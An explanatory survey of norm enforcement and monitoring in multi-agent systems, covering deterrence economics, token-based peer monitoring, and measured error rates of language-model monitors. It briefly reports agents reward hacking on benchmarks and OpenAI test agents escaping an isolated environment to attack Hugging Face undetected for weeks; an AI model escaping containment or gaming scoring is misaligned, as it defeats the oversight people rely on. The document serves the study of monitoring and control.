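The economist Gary Becker made this trade-off famous in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats offenders as people who weigh the gain from an offence against the likelihood and severity of punishment. Checks take labour and equipment, whereas raising a fine costs the authority almost nothing. If offenders care only about their average payoff, the authority can save money by checking less and fining more. In the Parking World, an organisation could cut the detection probability from 0.1 to 0.01, raise the sanction from 4.5 to 49.5 and leave parking just as unattractive.

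A large fine fails to deter if offenders cannot pay it. An agent that owns 10 units cannot pay a fine of 49.5. In an open system the limit may be lower still, because an agent can abandon its identity and rejoin under another. If a new identity costs 2 units, raising the fine above 2 has no extra effect. The organisation would then have to detect at least a fifth of violations to make parking unprofitable.

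Imposing the maximum penalty for a minor violation also leaves no harsher penalty for a serious one. If illegal parking already brings the largest sanction available, a driver who has decided to park illegally has no further penalty to deter them from blocking an ambulance as well.

The harm from false alarms grows with the sanction too. Suppose the monitor wrongly reports one in a thousand drivers who pass through the middle cell without stopping. With a sanction of 49.5, an innocent driver loses 0.0495 per pass on average, which is more than a driver loses by visiting an ordinary cell.

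Rare sanctions are also hard to learn from. At a detection probability of 0.01, a driver who parks 100 times has a 37 per cent chance of escaping sanction entirely. A driver who does so gains 50 units and has no first-hand evidence that anybody checks. Becker's argument assumes that offenders know the odds, but an agent that relies on its own experience may badly misjudge them.

### Mistaken beliefs about detection

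Meneguzzi and colleagues trained eleven agents in the Parking World, each at a different detection probability, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They then placed all eleven in a world where the probability was 0.5. For each agent, they compared the reward it expected from the no-parking cell with the reward the cell actually gave.

The agents trained on probabilities below 0.5 received less reward than they expected because they underestimated how often they would be sanctioned. Those trained on probabilities above 0.5 overestimated the expected penalty for parking in the cell, but if they followed their policy and didn't park there, they received the reward they expected.

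A driver who underestimates the chance of detection parks, pays the fine and has a reason to revise the estimate. But a driver who overestimates it stays away and never learns how often the organisation checks, so the false belief can last indefinitely.

Meneguzzi and colleagues write that the agents who overestimate detection could earn more by exploiting the weaker enforcement. This is wrong under their own pay-offs. Parking still loses 0.25 on average when the detection probability is 0.5, so these agents choose the right action despite their false belief. Overestimating detection lowers a driver's pay-off only if the true probability is below the threshold of about a third and the believed one is above it. If the true probability were 0.1, for example, a driver who believed it was 0.5 would miss out on an average of 0.35 per stop.

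An organisation could create such beliefs deliberately. Meneguzzi and colleagues suggest monitoring an agent closely when it first joins, while it is still learning quickly, and relaxing once its estimate of the chance of a sanction has settled. Suppose a new driver believes that nobody checks, so its estimate starts at 0. After each stop, it moves the estimate halfway towards 1 if it was sanctioned and halfway towards 0 if it was not. A single sanction raises the estimate to 0.5, and parking no longer looks worthwhile. The organisation can then reduce the detection probability for this driver to 0.1 and still get full compliance.

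### Why mistaken beliefs are a fragile deterrent

The plan works only while the driver never tests its belief. Many learning programs occasionally try an action that looks inferior, in case their estimates are wrong. If the driver above parks once as a test, it has a 90 per cent chance of escaping a sanction. If it escapes, its estimate drops to 0.25, low enough for parking to look profitable again. A driver whose learning has slowed would need more tests, but each unpunished stop would still lower its estimate. *Reinforcement Learning of Normative Monitoring Intensities* (Li, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2015) describes agents that start with no knowledge of how likely detection is and learn by trial and error. Agents of this kind could undo the deception.

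Drivers can also learn from one another. If a thousand cars run the same program and pool their records, all of them learn when one breaks a rule without being caught. An agent that knows newcomers are checked more often can comply until the checks become less frequent. Each time an agent rejoins under a new identity, the organisation has to monitor it closely again.

Even a successful deception has disadvantages. A driver with a medical emergency who overestimates the risk might lose time looking for a legal space. If the deception became public, agents would have reason to distrust everything else the organisation announced about enforcement, including true claims.

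The organisation can also form mistaken beliefs. If it lowers the detection probability, violations can rise while reports of them fall, as with the weakened speed limit. Anyone who doesn't allow for the missed violations could mistake the fall in reports for an improvement.

In *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026) model an authority that uses records of past infractions to decide when and how intensively to monitor. Those decisions determine what data it collects next. They find that the historical data are worthless to a myopic authority. An organisation that lowers its detection probability therefore needs to consider the information it will lose as well as the savings.

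### Paying for monitoring with fines

Designers can also choose a low detection probability to save money. In *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement*, Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi (2014) ask whether fines can cover the cost of enforcement while keeping violations at a tolerable level. Earlier methods optimized the choice of monitors within a fixed budget.

In the simulation, agents travel along lanes and are obliged to move in a particular direction in each one. Each agent knows its own position but not the others', so agents travelling the wrong way can obstruct others. When an agent tries to move, there is a 1 per cent chance that it stays where it is. When the organisation detects a violation, it fines the agent and turns it in the required direction. The agents are selfish and know the probability of detection, so mistaken beliefs about it don't distort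 the results.

The organisation pays for monitoring, at a cost that rises exponentially with the detection probability and the number of agents, and pays a fixed 0.05 units for each sanction it imposes. Fagundes and colleagues ran the simulation for a million steps at each of several detection probabilities between 0.01 and 0.13. With ten agents, enforcement covered its costs up to a detection probability of about 0.09 and was most profitable at 0.03.

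As Fagundes and colleagues point out, the most profitable level may be a poor choice. With so little risk of detection, selfish agents may break the rules often enough to defeat their purpose. The organisation earns money only when it fines agents for violating norms, so it would lose its income if it deterred everybody. At the profit peak, it has a financial reason to tolerate violations it could prevent.

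The figures depend on the cost functions that Fagundes and colleagues chose for this example. The paper also gives two values for the fine, 0.1 units in the description and 1.0 in the formal statement of the norm, so it is hard to judge how strongly the agents were deterred at each level. But the conflict between profit and compliance does not depend on the exact amount.

### Monitors that would rather not check

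So far we have assumed that the organisation controls the detection probability directly. If it delegates monitoring, the monitor decides how carefully to look. Few reported violations could then mean that everyone complied or that the monitor did nothing.

A higher expected punishment can weaken deterrence, because it can lower the greatest monitoring effort that an authority is able to induce. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2014) show this in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, where the authority can observe how many offenders its monitor caught, but not how hard the monitor looked or how many people offended. Becker's recommendation to raise the fine and check less depends on the authority being able to choose the fine and the level of monitoring separately.

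In an open system, an organisation may also be unable to collect the fines that would pay for monitoring. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, by Alechina, Halpern, Kash and Logan, avoids this problem by having agents check each other's posts in return for tokens. Tokens are valuable only because an agent needs one to submit a post of its own, so agents have a reason to earn them and the organisation doesn't have to pay for monitoring.

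The first version of the model deals with accidental violations. In each round, a randomly chosen agent wants to post something. Publishing a post is worth 1 to that agent whether or not it breaks a norm. A fixed share $b$ of posts are bad, meaning that they break a norm, but the agents posting them do not know this. Checking a post takes the monitor a small amount of effort, $\alpha$. If the monitor finds a violation, it can prove the violation, and the system discards the post before anyone else sees it.

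The procedure has four steps:

1. The agent that wants to post gives one token to a randomly chosen agent that has not reached the maximum holding.
2. Every agent with fewer than $k$ tokens volunteers to monitor, and the system picks one of them at random.
3. The chosen monitor checks the post. If the post is good, the system publishes it and the monitor earns nothing.
4. If the post is bad, the system discards it, and a randomly chosen agent with enough tokens gives the monitor $1/b$ tokens.

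If a fifth of posts are bad, a monitor earns five tokens for each one it finds. On average it earns $0.2 \times 5 = 1$ token per check, which is also the price of posting. A monitor that pretends to check saves the effort but earns nothing.

An uninvolved agent pays the reward so that the total number of tokens held by agents stays constant. If the organisation collected the fees and paid the rewards itself, agents would have too few tokens to post after a run of good posts, and so many after a run of bad ones that nobody would need to monitor. Charging the offender would also keep the total constant, but agents would then need tokens in reserve for a possible penalty before they could post. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018) add in the journal version, *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, that random payment costs each agent the same on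 average, because accidental violations are random as well.

### What the proof guarantees for accidental violations

The main result is that honest monitoring can be an approximate Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain more than a small tolerance by changing only its own behaviour. For any tolerance, however small, some threshold $k$ achieves this if there are enough agents and they are patient enough. In this equilibrium, monitors check every post, so the system catches every violation.

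The result follows from the risk of running out of tokens. An agent with none cannot post, so it volunteers when its holding runs low. If many others are also volunteering, it may wait a long time for its turn, so it should start while it still has a larger reserve. In a large system, the distribution of tokens becomes predictable, which lets each agent estimate the competition and choose the threshold below which it volunteers.

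In another equilibrium, nobody volunteers to monitor and the system publishes every post unchecked. Alechina, Halpern, Kash and Logan suggest that the organisation announce the equilibrium it wants and ask agents to follow it. The organisation could also threaten to shut the system down if nobody monitors.

Their simulations test whether the distribution of tokens settles as predicted. With 1,000 agents, it stayed close to the prediction for a million rounds. Even from an extreme starting point, it came close after about five rounds per agent. With 100 agents, the largest deviations were ten times as big, though possibly still tolerable. The simulated agents were programmed to follow the threshold rule, so these results do not show whether real agents would choose to monitor.

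Newcomers start with no tokens, because otherwise an agent could spend its initial allowance, leave and rejoin under another name to collect a new one. Random selection also limits collusion. Two agents who want one to post something bad and the other to collect the reward cannot choose who checks the post or who pays. The token records are a weaker point. In the basic version, every agent records everybody's tokens, and the system stops if any two records disagree, so a single malicious agent could halt it by lying unless the designer adds a procedure for reaching agreement despite false reports.

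### When agents break norms on purpose

Perfect enforcement is impossible when a bad post is worth more to its author than a good one. If monitors caught every bad post, nobody would submit one, since a discarded post is worth nothing. Monitors would then never earn a reward, so they would stop checking and merely claim to have found no violations. Agents could then safely submit bad posts, so the system could not have been in equilibrium.

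The second version of the mechanism therefore tolerates a small rate of attempted violations, $\beta^*$. Let $\kappa > 1$ be the value of publishing a bad post, compared with 1 for a good one. After an agent has submitted its post, the system decides at random whether to have it checked, with probability $1 - 1/\kappa$. A bad post then escapes with probability $1/\kappa$, so it is worth

$$\frac{1}{\kappa} \times \kappa = 1$$

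on average, exactly as much as a good one. The author has no reason to prefer either.

Monitors earn $1/\beta^*$ tokens for each bad post they find, so they need a steady supply of violations to make checking worthwhile. If agents submitted fewer bad posts than the tolerated rate, monitors would earn too little. The system therefore tracks the share of bad posts, $\beta$, and adjusts the probability of a check to

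$$1 - \frac{\beta^*}{\beta\kappa}.$$

For example, suppose a bad post is worth 4 and the designer tolerates a rate of 2 per cent.

| Share of bad posts so far | Probability of a check | Average value of a bad post | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 2 | Agents want to submit more bad posts |
| 2% | 0.75 | 1 | Agents are indifferent |
| 4% | 0.875 | 0.5 | Agents want to submit fewer bad posts |

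The system makes these adjustments only after an initial period and only when the observed share differs clearly from the target, since small differences could be chance. Alechina, Halpern, Kash and Logan prove that this version also has an approximate equilibrium, in which the share of bad posts is exactly $\beta^*$. The designer can set $\beta^*$ as low as they like, but not to zero.

Lowering the target makes violations rarer but does not raise the monitor's detection rate. In the example, the system catches three-quarters of bad posts whether they make up 2 per cent or 0.2 per cent of submissions. The other quarter reach the website, so with a 2 per cent target, one post in 200 is an undetected violation. If a bad post were worth only 1.25, the system would check a fifth of posts and miss four-fifths of the violations.

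At the other extreme, a bad post worth 50 would require checking 98 per cent of posts. This rate is so high because an offender who is caught loses little more than the post. Becker's alternative, a larger penalty with fewer checks, is unavailable if offenders can leave and return under another name.

The designer also has to know how much agents gain from violations. Suppose the designer sets the system to check 75 per cent of posts, assuming that agents value a bad post at 4, but one agent values it at 6. That agent gains 1.5 on average from each bad post and has no reason to submit a good one. The adjustment responds to the overall share of bad posts, so in a large system one such agent might never trigger it.

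### When nobody can prove a violation

Both versions assume that a monitor can prove what it found. On Wikipedia, contributors can honestly disagree about whether an article is balanced, so a monitor may have no proof. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2017) address this case in *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* by replacing the single monitor with a randomly chosen committee. The system publishes a submission only if more than half the committee finds it acceptable.

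The system has no independent way to check a verdict, so it pays members according to whether they agree with the committee. This technique, called peer prediction, relies on the fact that people who examine the same submission carefully will usually reach the same conclusion. If a fifth of submissions are bad, the payments in tokens are roughly as follows:

| Member's verdict | Committee finds it acceptable | Committee finds it unacceptable |
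|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 0 | −1 |
| Unacceptable | −1 | Just under 4 |

These amounts make guessing unprofitable if the other members are honest. A member who always answers "acceptable" never gains anything and sometimes loses a token. One who always answers "unacceptable" gains just under 4 tokens a fifth of the time and loses 1 the rest of the time, for an average slightly below zero. A member who checks honestly earns about 0.8 tokens on average.

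The submitter pays the rewards. If a committee of ten unanimously rejected a submission, the submitter would owe almost 40 tokens. Agents therefore need a large reserve before they can submit anything, which the single-monitor version did not require.

A larger committee makes fewer mistakes. If each member misjudges a tenth of submissions, independently of the others, a committee of ten approves a bad submission about 0.015 per cent of the time. It rejects a good one about 0.16 per cent of the time, because a tied vote counts as a rejection. The cost of checking limits the size of the committee. If each check costs a tenth of the value of a submission, ten checks use up the whole value, and participating is no longer worthwhile. Alechina and colleagues propose checking in two stages to reduce the number of monitors needed.

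Honest checking is again only one of several equilibria. If every member always answers "acceptable", they all agree, nobody loses a token and nobody has to read anything. Alechina and colleagues expect honest checking to prevail because most members of such a community want its standards upheld. This is plausible for Wikipedia volunteers, but less so for agents that care only about getting their own work published.

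The error rates also depend on members making mistakes independently. If the whole committee shares a blind spot, all ten members can approve the same bad article, and each will receive an honest monitor's payment.

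## Monitors that see the full record and misjudge it

Language models that monitor other agents can misjudge a record they have read in full, just as a member of a Wikipedia committee can misjudge an article. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens on a related task. They collected 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating language-model agents. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. Language models then read the same logs and tried to identify both.

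Zhang and colleagues compared three ways for a model to find the error in a log: reading it all at once, going through it one step at a time until it found the error, or repeatedly deciding which half contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5 per cent for naming the agent responsible and 14.2 per cent for naming the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing, and accuracy fell as the logs got longer. Models designed for extended reasoning were also too unreliable for practical use. If an organisation sanctioned whichever agent the best method named, almost half of its sanctions would fall on the wrong agent.

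Some of these errors may occur because the question is hard, as the human annotators were also unsure about some logs. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore collects several expert views of each failure instead of a single correct answer.

A failed task is also different from a violated norm. A booking agent may reserve the right flight without asking the customer to confirm, which completes the task but breaks a rule. Another agent may follow every rule but fail the task because it miscopied a number. The models in this experiment had the information that every run had failed, so the experiment could not test whether they would raise false alarms about successful runs. The results show how hard it is to interpret a complete log, but they do not measure how often a monitor misses violations or accuses compliant agents.

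### How often language models misjudge compliance

Researchers on normative systems were testing language models as monitors by 2024, and *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (2024) found ChatGPT-4 promising in that role. Later studies use longer records and more detailed rules.

In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested models on 318 simulated customer-service conversations for airlines, insurers and health-care companies. They gave the simulated agent altered guidelines, so they knew which of its turns broke the real ones. The conversations averaged 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations. The table gives the range across the three industries, in per cent.

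| Model | Violating turns missed | Compliant turns misjudged | Conversations judged entirely correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16–22 | 7–8 | 28–47 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5–9 | 8–12 | 49–57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10–18 | 13–22 | 21–39 |
| Small model trained for the task | 11–13 | 11–13 | 39–51 |

The third column gives an upper limit on false alarms, because it includes turns that a model correctly judged compliant but linked to the wrong guideline. These turns made up more than half of GPT-5's errors on compliant turns.

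GPT-5 was often too strict with compliant agents and too lenient with violators. In one health-care conversation, the guideline told the agent to send a link to the customer's chosen contact channel. The agent promised to send it to "this call channel", which an earlier step had established was the only one available, but GPT-5 reported a violation. In the airline conversations, GPT-5 sometimes judged an agent compliant even though it kept talking when the guideline required a transfer to a human.

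Yang and colleagues kept only violations that another language model had failed to detect, so the share of missed violations is probably higher than it would be in everyday use. Newer models do much better than older ones. GPT-4o, the main model in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, missed 43 to 49 per cent of the same violating turns.

A monitor can also err almost entirely in the other direction. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to pose as a customer and look for ways a flight-booking agent would break its 20 policies. Ordinary code could check 16 of the policies. The other four, such as obtaining explicit confirmation, required some interpretation, so a language model helped judge them.

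Mishra and colleagues compared a language-model judge with human labels on 207 policy instances. The judge flagged 77 per cent of them as violations, while the humans flagged 20 per cent. The judge missed 4 violations but raised 121 false alarms, so about three-quarters of its flags were wrong. Its verdicts had also served as rewards during training, so the simulated customer could earn rewards for provoking false alarms. Mishra and colleagues therefore rescored their results using fixed rules.

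These comparisons treat the human labels as correct, but people sometimes disagree about the right label. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of about 60,000 pairs, each consisting of a policy and a record of a web agent's actions. Several large models labelled 86 to 88 per cent of the test pairs correctly. When people independently relabelled 287 pairs, they agreed with the original labels 89.8 per cent of the time. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be errors in the labels, and a difference of one or two points between models is weak evidence that one is better.

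### Correct judgements that never become verdicts

A model can detect a violation and still fail to report it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language model scored each conversation, and an automatic gate decided whether it had failed. In one batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, while the gate flagged none.

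The judge had often spotted the problem. In 125 of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug. Of these notes, 114 described trouble with the customer's basket or with the rule that the agent must get confirmation before placing an order. But the scoring form had categories only for understanding the customer's intent, matching the brand's tone and personalising the service. The judge filed 113 of the 114 notes under tone. These scores did not affect the gate, which responded only to technical failures, such as the agent not replying.

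Some defects in this study were not norm violations, and the study covers only one company's system. But a better language model would not have helped, because the gate would not have used its scores either. The designer would have to add the missing categories and connect them to the gate.

Monitors written in ordinary code avoid some errors of interpretation but need records in a form they can process. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a scheme that compensates users when an agent breaks a promise, such as never sending data to an unapproved address. Its checker, which applies fixed rules to the log, detected 451 of 709 violations and wrongly flagged 20 of 298 compliant runs.

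In one false alarm, a user asked an agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address in the request. The checker flagged the email because the address was not on its list of approved recipients. A person reading the log would have seen that the user had approved the address. The checker also missed many violations because the logs recorded the user's consent only in conversation. When the researchers had agents record consent and similar information in a fixed format, the number of detected violations rose to 566.

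### Why most accusations can be wrong

A monitor with low error rates can still be wrong about most of the runs it flags if violations are rare. In a hypothetical example, a system completes 10,000 runs, of which 100 contain a violation. The monitor misses 10 per cent of violations and flags 2 per cent of compliant runs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
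| Compliant runs | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 288 flagged runs (about 31 per cent) contain a violation. If the organisation sanctioned every flagged agent, more than two-thirds of its sanctions would be undeserved.

In general, if $p$ is the share of runs with a violation, $m$ the share of violations missed and $f$ the share of compliant runs flagged, the proportion of flags that are correct is

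$$\frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + (1-p)f}.$$

The result depends heavily on $p$. About 42 per cent of the pairs in Wen and colleagues' set are violations. If violations were that common here, 97 per cent of the same monitor's flags would be correct. Test sets usually contain many violations because researchers need enough of them to measure detection, so a monitor's flags can be correct far more often in a test than in use.

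Overall accuracy is also misleading. The monitor in the example judges 97.9 per cent of runs correctly, but a monitor that never flagged anything would judge 99 per cent correctly.

False alarms also accumulate when a monitor checks each action separately and flags the whole run if any action looks wrong. As *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) points out, if each of $n$ independent checks has probability $f$ of a false alarm, the chance of flagging a compliant run is

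$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

The paper tests its monitor on 114 multi-agent runs with an average of 15 recorded calls each. If the monitor had a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent per call, it would flag about 26 per cent of compliant runs of that length. In the example, it would raise roughly 2,600 false alarms instead of 198.

### Combining verdicts that may be wrong

Unlike a correct monitor, one that makes mistakes can add false alarms. Suppose two monitors with the same error rates check the same 10,000 runs. The designer can flag a run if either monitor reports a violation or only if both do.

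| Errors | Rule for flagging a run | Violations missed | Compliant runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Either monitor reports it | 1 | 392 |
| Independent | Both monitors report it | 19 | 4 |
| Identical | Either rule | 10 | 198 |

If the monitors' errors are independent, both miss a violation with probability $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, so accepting either report as enough misses one violation in 100. It also almost doubles the false alarms, because each monitor adds its own. Requiring both reports removes nearly all the false alarms but misses 19 violations in 100. If the monitors always make the same mistakes, adding the second one has no effect under either rule.

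Real monitors fall somewhere between these cases. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two judges in a group of ten language models. They estimate that the ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for the effective size of a correlated sample gives the same result:

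$$\frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5.$$

Even a correlation of 0.21 makes it much more common for two monitors to make the same rare error. If it applied to both missed violations and false alarms in the example, both monitors would miss about 3 violations, compared with 1 if their errors were independent, and both would flag about 45 compliant runs, compared with 4. An organisation that assumed independence and sanctioned agents only when the monitors agreed would therefore punish about eleven times as many innocent agents as it expected.

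Choosing monitors from different companies does not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but so do more accurate models in general. Hossain and colleagues also found stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another type of model, built specifically for judging, also tended to be wrong on the same cases.

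Shared errors can undermine a majority vote too. The insurance study used the majority verdict of three language models to label runs on two of its test sets, then compared the labels with those of human annotators on 30 runs from each. On the set of workplace tasks, the committee agreed with the humans on 24 of the 30 runs but found only one of the five violations they had identified. Five violations are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, but 80 per cent agreement clearly did not mean that the committee could reliably detect violations.

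A language-model monitor may work better when paired with a simpler monitor than with a second language model. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for runs in which an agent wrongly claimed to have completed its task. For the same amount of human review, simple classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many of these runs as the best language-model judge. False claims of success are not necessarily norm violations, so this advantage may not extend to detecting norm violations. Designers can check by testing combinations of monitors on trusted examples, as Hossain and colleagues recommend for choosing a voting method.

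### Why missed violations are hard to count

A designer can estimate false alarms by having people review the flagged runs, but missed violations are scattered among the unflagged ones. In the example, 9,712 unflagged runs contain 10 violations, or about one in 971. If people reviewed 500 of these runs at random, there would be a 60 per cent chance that the sample contained no violations. Reviewers also make mistakes, and if they wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the compliant runs, the sample would yield about five false alarms and an average of 0.5 real violations.

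Searching again with a better method often reveals more violations, but it does not show how many remain. Stein, Brown and colleagues (2026) looked for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in a test's scoring instead of doing the task. On CyBench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they found nearly four times as many cases as previous audits had. Anyone relying on the earlier audits would have greatly underestimated how many cases were missed, and the new search may have missed some too.

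An audit can also come too early, after a violation has happened but before anyone has discovered it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July, 12 days after the agents breached the first safeguards, according to the Romanian news report *Povestea celor 12 zile în care OpenAI a pierdut controlul* (Libertatea). *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026) dates the first successful attack by agents on an internal OpenAI server to 26 May, almost eight weeks before that discovery.

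### Planting violations

Designers can measure how many violations a monitor misses by adding known ones to the records. Yang and colleagues did this by altering the agent's guidelines. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a successor to Zhang and colleagues' data, which applies the idea to task failures. Its creators inserted one error into each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 cases in which the error made the run fail, so they know which agent and step caused each failure without reconstructing it afterwards.

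When a monitor is tested on runs with planted faults, it should also judge the original runs. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in the records of a simulated support desk. A judge that read only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34 to 76 per cent of runs with four types of fault, but it could not have detected these faults because none of them changed the reply. It flagged the original, faultless runs just as often. When told to check every step, the same model found every fault of these types and flagged none of the 100 faultless runs. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the share of original runs flagged from the share of altered runs flagged, which would have given the first judge a score of zero.

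A small number of planted violations gives only a rough estimate of a monitor's miss rate. If a monitor misses 5 out of 50, its true miss rate could plausibly be from about 4 to 21 per cent. The planted violations also have to resemble real ones. A monitor that catches every crude violation may miss subtle ones, and a test made up of unusually subtle violations, like Yang and colleagues', can make a monitor look worse than it is.

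With reliable error rates, a designer can estimate the total number of violations from the number of flags. Zhang, Wang and Lei apply a formula for this purpose that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If $a$ is the share of runs that the monitor flags, the estimated share with a violation is

$$\frac{a-f}{1-m-f}.$$

In the example, $a$ is 0.0288, so the estimate is $0.0088/0.88 = 0.01$, or 100 violations in 10,000 runs. This is exactly right, but it is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the designer believed $f$ was 2.5 per cent instead of 2, the estimate would fall to about 43 violations. The formula gives no answer for the coffee brand's gate, which never flagged a quality problem. There, $a$ and $f$ are 0 and $m$ is 1, so the result is zero divided by zero.

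### Comparing what two monitors find

The overlap between two monitors can provide an estimate without any planted violations. Suppose that people have checked the flags and removed the false alarms. The first monitor found 60 real violations and the second found 50, of which 40 were the same. The first monitor therefore found 40 of the second monitor's 50, or 80 per cent. If it also found 80 per cent of all violations, the total is

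$$\frac{60 \times 50}{40} = 75.$$

Together, the monitors found $60 + 50 - 40 = 70$ different violations, leaving about 5 that neither found. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

The estimate assumes that the second monitor is equally likely to find a violation whether or not the first found it. If the monitors specialise in different violations, they share few findings and the estimate is too high. With two language models, the estimate is more likely to be too low, because they tend to find the same easy violations and miss the same difficult ones.

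Suppose that agents had committed 25 more violations, each by acting on an order that the customer had changed several turns earlier, and that neither monitor could follow such changes. The monitors' findings would be the same, so the estimate would still be 75 violations with 5 missed, when there were actually 100 with 30 missed. Planting violations of this kind would reveal the blind spot, but the designer would first have to think of it.
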